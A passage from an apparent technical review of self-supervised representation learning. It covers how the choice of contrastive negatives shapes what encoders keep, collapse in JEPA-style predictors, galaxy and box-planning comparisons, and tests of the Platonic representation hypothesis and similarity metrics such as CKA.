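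At $\sigma = 3$, longer trajectories lowered the worst error over all correlation times towards the supervised baseline, and the excess over that baseline followed roughly a power law in the trajectory length. With across-trajectory negatives, the worst error stayed near chance at every length. Longer videos also give each within-trajectory comparison more negatives and let the dot cover more of the square, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. The number of negatives can't explain why within-trajectory negatives work, though, because a 17-frame video supplies at most 16, whereas the across-trajectory batches supplied between 63 and 511.

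The method also needs each trajectory to cover much of what the system can do. If a pendulum barely moves, its frames give the encoder little to distinguish. But if it completes more than one swing, some negatives show the same physical state as the positive, and the loss pushes their representations apart.

Ziarko and colleagues trained a standard contrastive encoder on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a maze whose walls stay fixed during a game but differ between games. The encoder matched frames by their walls and identified the positives in training almost perfectly, but its distances were a poor guide to the number of moves between positions. Drawing two pairs from each game improved the distances, because some of the negatives then came from the same maze as the positives.

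Using only same-game negatives made the results worse, possibly because one game visits a tiny fraction of the possible positions, whereas the dot can cross much of its square in one video. How such negatives were added also mattered, since the method failed in Sokoban when the researchers instead gave each comparison an extra same-game frame with no positive partner of its own.

### Latent predictors without negatives

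Gulati and Nemenman leave open whether a similar change would help latent predictors that don't use negatives. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty on the overall distribution of single representations can't prevent the problem. If the background varies continuously between episodes, some function of it follows a standard Gaussian, or whatever distribution the penalty requires. An encoder that returns this function satisfies the penalty, and its prediction loss is zero because its output is constant within each episode.

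This covers VICReg and the Gaussian penalty in LeJEPA. It doesn't contradict the recovery theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which assumes that no latent stays fixed. It also doesn't apply when every episode has the same background, because a constant can't produce a Gaussian output, so simulated environments of this kind can hide the failure. *MotionJEPA* (2026) gave each simulated episode its own fixed wood-texture background and found that a current latent world model became much worse at planning.

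The closest equivalent of within-trajectory negatives is to pool all frames of each episode before testing whether the representations look Gaussian. If an encoder represents every frame of an episode identically, the pool then contains many copies of the same representation, which raises the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried this on videos of real robots, and every run still collapsed onto the background. In the runs that lasted beyond 50 epochs, changes within an episode accounted for less than 2% of the representation's variance. Heavier penalties delayed the collapse, so penalty weights above those they tested might work better.

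Adding inverse dynamics prevented the collapse, because an encoder whose output is constant within an episode carries no information about the individual actions. But in the three-dot experiment, inverse dynamics alone did not recover the stationary dot.

### A nuisance that looks like a natural latent

Fixed noise counts as a nuisance because the experimenter wants the model to recover the dot, not because of the structure of the data. Outside the small area around the dot, each pixel shows the same noise in every frame, so any single frame contains nearly the whole noise pattern. The pattern is therefore approximately redundant in the sense of Wentworth and Lorell.

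The noise doesn't fully mediate between neighbouring frames, because they also share the dot's approximate position. When two frames are far enough apart that the dot's position in one reveals little about its position in the other, the noise is close to a natural latent between them. Even for neighbouring frames, by the earlier theorem, any representation that mediates between them must approximately determine the noise pattern.

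An encoder trained with within-trajectory negatives can drop the pattern without contradicting the theorem, which requires two learners' latents to match only when the learners agree on the distribution of the observations. The two encoders receive the same videos, but their losses model different distributions. The pattern carries information across the whole collection of videos because it varies there, but it carries none within a single trajectory, where it is constant.

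This interpretation applies the definitions of natural latents to the moving-dot world. Neither Gulati and Nemenman nor Wentworth and Lorell proposes it. It makes the natural abstraction view harder to test, because one could attribute almost any disagreement between learners to a difference in distribution. A fair test would have to specify the distribution before training. There may be no single right choice, since a smear on the lens is noise to someone studying pendulums but useful to someone sorting videos by camera.

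### Pair selection as part of the objective

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) found early evidence in speech that the source of negatives matters. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, they trained a contrastive model on recordings of many speakers and tested how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds. Accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from mixed speakers and 65.5% with negatives from the same speaker. When they excluded the current recording from the negatives, accuracy fell to 57.3% for mixed speakers but only to 64.6% for the same speaker. These results are consistent with the speaker's voice serving as a shortcut, much like fixed noise in a video.

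*Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) states that its contrastive models use negatives from the same speaker, and that unrestricted negatives might lead models to encode speakers and sounds differently. A study that compares contrastive learning with reconstruction should report where its negatives come from, how many there are and how far apart in time the positives are. It should also vary the source of the negatives, since a result from one source may not hold for another.

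The three-dot world would suit such a test if the researcher added background noise that stayed fixed within each trajectory. Across-trajectory negatives should favour encoding the noise and the stationary dot, while within-trajectory negatives should favour encoding the action-controlled dot. A mixture might preserve some of each. But no choice between these negatives would train the encoder to keep the stationary dot and drop the noise, because both are constant within a trajectory and vary between trajectories. To do that, the researcher would also have to change the positives by redrawing the noise between the two members of a pair, as augmentation does with style.

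## Evidence from images and pretrained networks

Real images depend on latent variables that nobody planted, but researchers can sometimes measure a few of these variables without using the images. For example, astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance and mass from its spectrum, so they can test whether an encoder trained only on pictures of galaxies represents these properties.

### Galaxies in two surveys

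*Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 galaxies that appear in two sky surveys. Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) has sharper and deeper images, and the DESI Legacy survey covers more of the sky. A galaxy's two images show the same object with different blur, noise and calibration.

The model has two encoders and a decoder that generates a target picture. The physics encoder receives a picture of the same galaxy from the other survey. The instrument encoder receives pictures of up to five neighbouring galaxies from the target's own survey, because observing conditions change gradually across the sky. Neither encoder receives the target, so although the decoder outputs pixels, the task is closer to next-step prediction than to ordinary reconstruction.

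They then trained the same encoders with InfoNCE on the same galaxies. The physics encoder's positive pairs were the two pictures of each galaxy, and the instrument encoder's were neighbouring galaxies in the same survey. Small networks predicted each property from the frozen representations of 5,469 galaxies that the encoders had not seen in training.

| Property | Encoder | $R^2$, generative | $R^2$, InfoNCE |
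|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift (indicates distance) | Physics | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Mass in stars | Physics | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| Star formation per unit of mass | Physics | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Age of stars | Physics | 22.3% | 16.5% |
| Heavy-element content | Physics | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Shape, first component | Physics | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Shape, second component | Physics | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| Detection depth for galaxies | Instrument | 75.1% | 85.2% |
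| Detection depth for point sources | Instrument | 74.2% | 84.6% |
| Number of exposures | Instrument | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Dust in the foreground | Instrument | 59.1% | 77.0% |
| Blur in HSC | Instrument | 50.0% | 68.4% |

The generative version is better on six of the seven physical properties, by 1.5 to 5.8 points. InfoNCE is better on all five instrument properties, by 10 to 18 points. InfoNCE also separates the two groups better. The generative physics encoder still has an $R^2$ of 17.0% for detection depth, while the contrastive encoder's is about zero.

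Mercader-Perez and colleagues also trained a decoder on the frozen contrastive representations. Its squared error was 25.5% higher than the generative model's (43.1% higher for HSC and 20.3% for Legacy). This test favours the generative encoders because they were trained with their decoder on this task.

Their explanation is that a contrastive loss keeps only what the two images share, so the representation captures only the detail available in the blurrier survey. To test this, they predicted the physical properties from one survey's images at a time. For stellar mass, $R^2$ was 0.028 higher with HSC than with Legacy under the generative objective, but only 0.005 higher under InfoNCE. The HSC advantage was larger under the generative objective for all seven properties, although for two of them the difference was within the error.

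The theory doesn't fully support this explanation. The earlier argument about mediation implies that an optimal InfoNCE encoder and an optimal predictor of the full distribution must both keep all the information the pictures share, and neither needs to keep more. The difference probably arises because training falls short of that optimum. Like the fixed noise in the dot videos, a galaxy's shape and brightness may identify the matching picture so reliably that encoding finer detail hardly lowers the contrastive loss.

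They also suggest that the contrastive physics encoder drops foreground dust because nearby galaxies share it. But the physics encoder's negatives are the other target galaxies in the batch, and the instrument encoder's negatives are neighbours of those galaxies. If the instrument encoder's negatives come from other parts of the sky, as the paper states, the physics encoder's negatives do too, so dust would help to identify the partner.

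The comparison holds the encoders and the collection of galaxies fixed, but the models use the data differently. The contrastive encoders receive the target picture itself, compare it with negatives, and train through extra layers that the researchers later remove. The reported errors include only the variation from refitting the probe, not from retraining the encoders, so a second training run could change the smaller differences.

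The choice of pairs again had a large effect. When the researchers gave the generative model's instrument encoder random galaxies instead of neighbours, its $R^2$ for detection depth fell from 0.68 to 0.20. Changing the loss shifted that $R^2$ by only 0.10.

### Planning with pictures of boxes

An earlier comparison seems to favour contrastive learning much more strongly. In *Comparing Reconstruction- and Contrastive-based Models for Visual Task Planning*, Chamzas, Lippi and colleagues (2021) photographed four interchangeable boxes that a robot moved around a 3-by-3 grid, which allows 126 arrangements. The pictures also vary in ways that don't matter for the task, such as focus, background objects and, in one dataset, whether the camera is above or beside the grid.

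For each model, the researchers grouped the representations into clusters and linked two clusters if an action had led from one to the other. They then looked for the shortest paths from the start picture to the goal picture in each of 1,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs with at least one correct path.

| Model | View from above | Mixed views |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pictures) | 0% | 0% |
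| Autoencoder | 0% | 0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder with contrastive term | 0% | 0% |
| Variational autoencoder with contrastive term | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Contrastive, pairwise distances | 57.3% | 27.5% |
| Contrastive, InfoNCE-type loss | 98.3% | 78.7% |

The contrastive models were trained on positive pairs that showed the same arrangement of boxes under different conditions, which gave them strong information about what to ignore. The plain autoencoders received no such pairs. The result is consistent with the content-and-style theorem, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the pairing.

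More pairs also helped the mixed models. When Chamzas and colleagues added random pairs of pictures as examples of different arrangements, the planning success of the autoencoder with a contrastive term rose from 0% to 82.5% on the view from above. A model trained partly on reconstruction could therefore still support successful planning, given enough information about which pictures to separate.

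The raw pictures contain the positions of the boxes but also score 0%, because the planner needs pictures of the same arrangement to lie close together. The autoencoders' score of 0% therefore doesn't show that they lost the positions. In the mixed-view dataset, the autoencoder's clusters were slightly purer than the raw pictures' (0.87 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Like the test on robot videos in Scardecchia and Yang, this test measures how useful a representation is for one purpose.

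### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can compare pretrained networks with each other even without measured latents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is close to the convergence claim of the natural abstraction view.

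They measured similarity with *mutual nearest neighbours*. Take $n$ images with captions, and let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in a vision model's representation. Let $N_B(i)$ be the $k$ items whose captions are closest to caption $i$ in a language model's representation. The score is the average overlap,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\lvert N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)\rvert}{k} .$$

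It doesn't require the two representations to have the same width, and rotating either one leaves it unchanged.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks on a standard benchmark had more similar representations. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which with $k = 10$ means that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated representations would share about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

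They also gave a mathematical argument for contrastive encoders, whose optimal similarity scores reflect a density ratio. If images and captions were both lossless, one-to-one records of the same events, this ratio would be the same for both, and the two encoders would have the same dot products up to a constant.

The argument doesn't cover autoencoders, and real captions are far from lossless. Huh and colleagues expect that the information shared by two modalities will limit how similar their representations can become. They also acknowledge that specialised systems might not converge.

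Balestriero and LeCun prove a related result for JEPAs. Separately trained models of images and text have the same solution up to a rotation if their positive pairs relate the same states of the world. They report that their encoder with 109 million parameters aligns better across modalities than language models 660 times its size. Scale alone therefore predicts similarity poorly, although their encoder and the language models differed in training data as well as objective.

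### Later tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. One of the usual scores is linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the covariances of two representations $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(A,B)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(A)\rVert_F\,\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(B)\rVert_F} .$$

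Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the two representations are independent random noise, each with 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 samples. Each chance correlation is tiny, but there are about a million of them, so CKA is near 0.5. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score depends on $k$ and $n$, not the width, and is about 0.01 here.

A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so this score rises with depth even if no layers match.

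To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search over layers. They took the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded and rescaled the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if $s$ was below $\tau$. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

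Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how fine-grained the test is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to millions while keeping $k$ small. Agreement between vision and language models dropped, while agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable. When $k$ was instead set to one hundredth of the collection's size, agreement across modalities was stable too. The nearest neighbours of a dog image may be any other dogs in a small collection, but among millions of images they may be dogs in the same pose, which a caption needn't mention.

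Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levels off for newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, traced much of this leveling off to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and correlated the similarity scores with the language models' results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

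| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and synthetic | 0.26 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 |

The trend on DOCCI held even when the captions were severely shortened, so length alone doesn't explain it. Similarity was unrelated to performance on a test of mathematical reasoning. On good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

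Other researchers disagree about how far the convergence goes. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) matches images with several captions and captions with several images, and reports that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions that people also make. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. Both findings can be true, because representations can agree on many neighbours without being linear transformations of each other.

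### The training objective and similarity between vision models

The comparisons across modalities vary almost everything at once. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at the objective. They computed the linear CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then tested whether pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another.

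The correlation between two datasets averaged 0.756 and depended more on the training objective than on architecture or model size. The pattern was most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for comparisons between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text. Models trained on images with text were the most similar to each other.

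This is evidence against the idea that the objective stops mattering once models are good enough. On ImageNet, which contains varied photographs, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that support for the Platonic hypothesis depends on the dataset.

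The study can't isolate the effect of the objective, as its authors acknowledge. Only models trained on images with text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was a supervised classifier. The "self-supervised" group includes both reconstruction and methods that match two views of an image, so it doesn't compare the two. These objectives also usually differ in augmentation, since reconstruction masks parts of an image and view matching crops and recolours it.

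### Similar networks can lack the same latent

Even without these confounds, two networks with very similar representations could both fail to recover the latents. In the videos with fixed background noise, two contrastive encoders could both group frames by noise pattern while neither represents the moving dot. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structures don't establish what the structures represent.

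A similarity score can also be high when a network is missing a latent. If one network represents 100 independent latents with equal variance and another represents only 99 of them, their linear CKA is $99/\sqrt{100 \times 99} \approx 0.995$, although the second network has an $R^2$ of 0 for the missing latent. If that latent had a smaller variance than the others, the score would be even closer to 1.

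The nearest-neighbour score between vision and language models is similarly insensitive in real networks. Herbst and colleagues compressed each representation to the principal components that held 40% of its variance, and for most models the score stayed the same or rose slightly. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had at least 1,536. A latent in the discarded directions could therefore be important for some task and have almost no effect on the score.

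The score also depends on the test images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data a researcher passes through it. If the lamp is red in every test image, the score can't show whether an encoder represents lamp colour.

A low linear CKA score doesn't prove that a latent is missing, either. If one network represents two independent latents with equal variance and another represents the same latents but makes the second ten times as large, their linear CKA is only 0.71, even though a linear probe recovers both latents perfectly from each network.

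Researchers could use planted worlds to measure how much these problems matter in practice. They could train the same encoder with each objective, compute the similarity of every pair of trained networks, and compare these scores with the $R^2$ of each latent. They could also remove one latent at a time from a supervised encoder and measure how far the similarity score falls.
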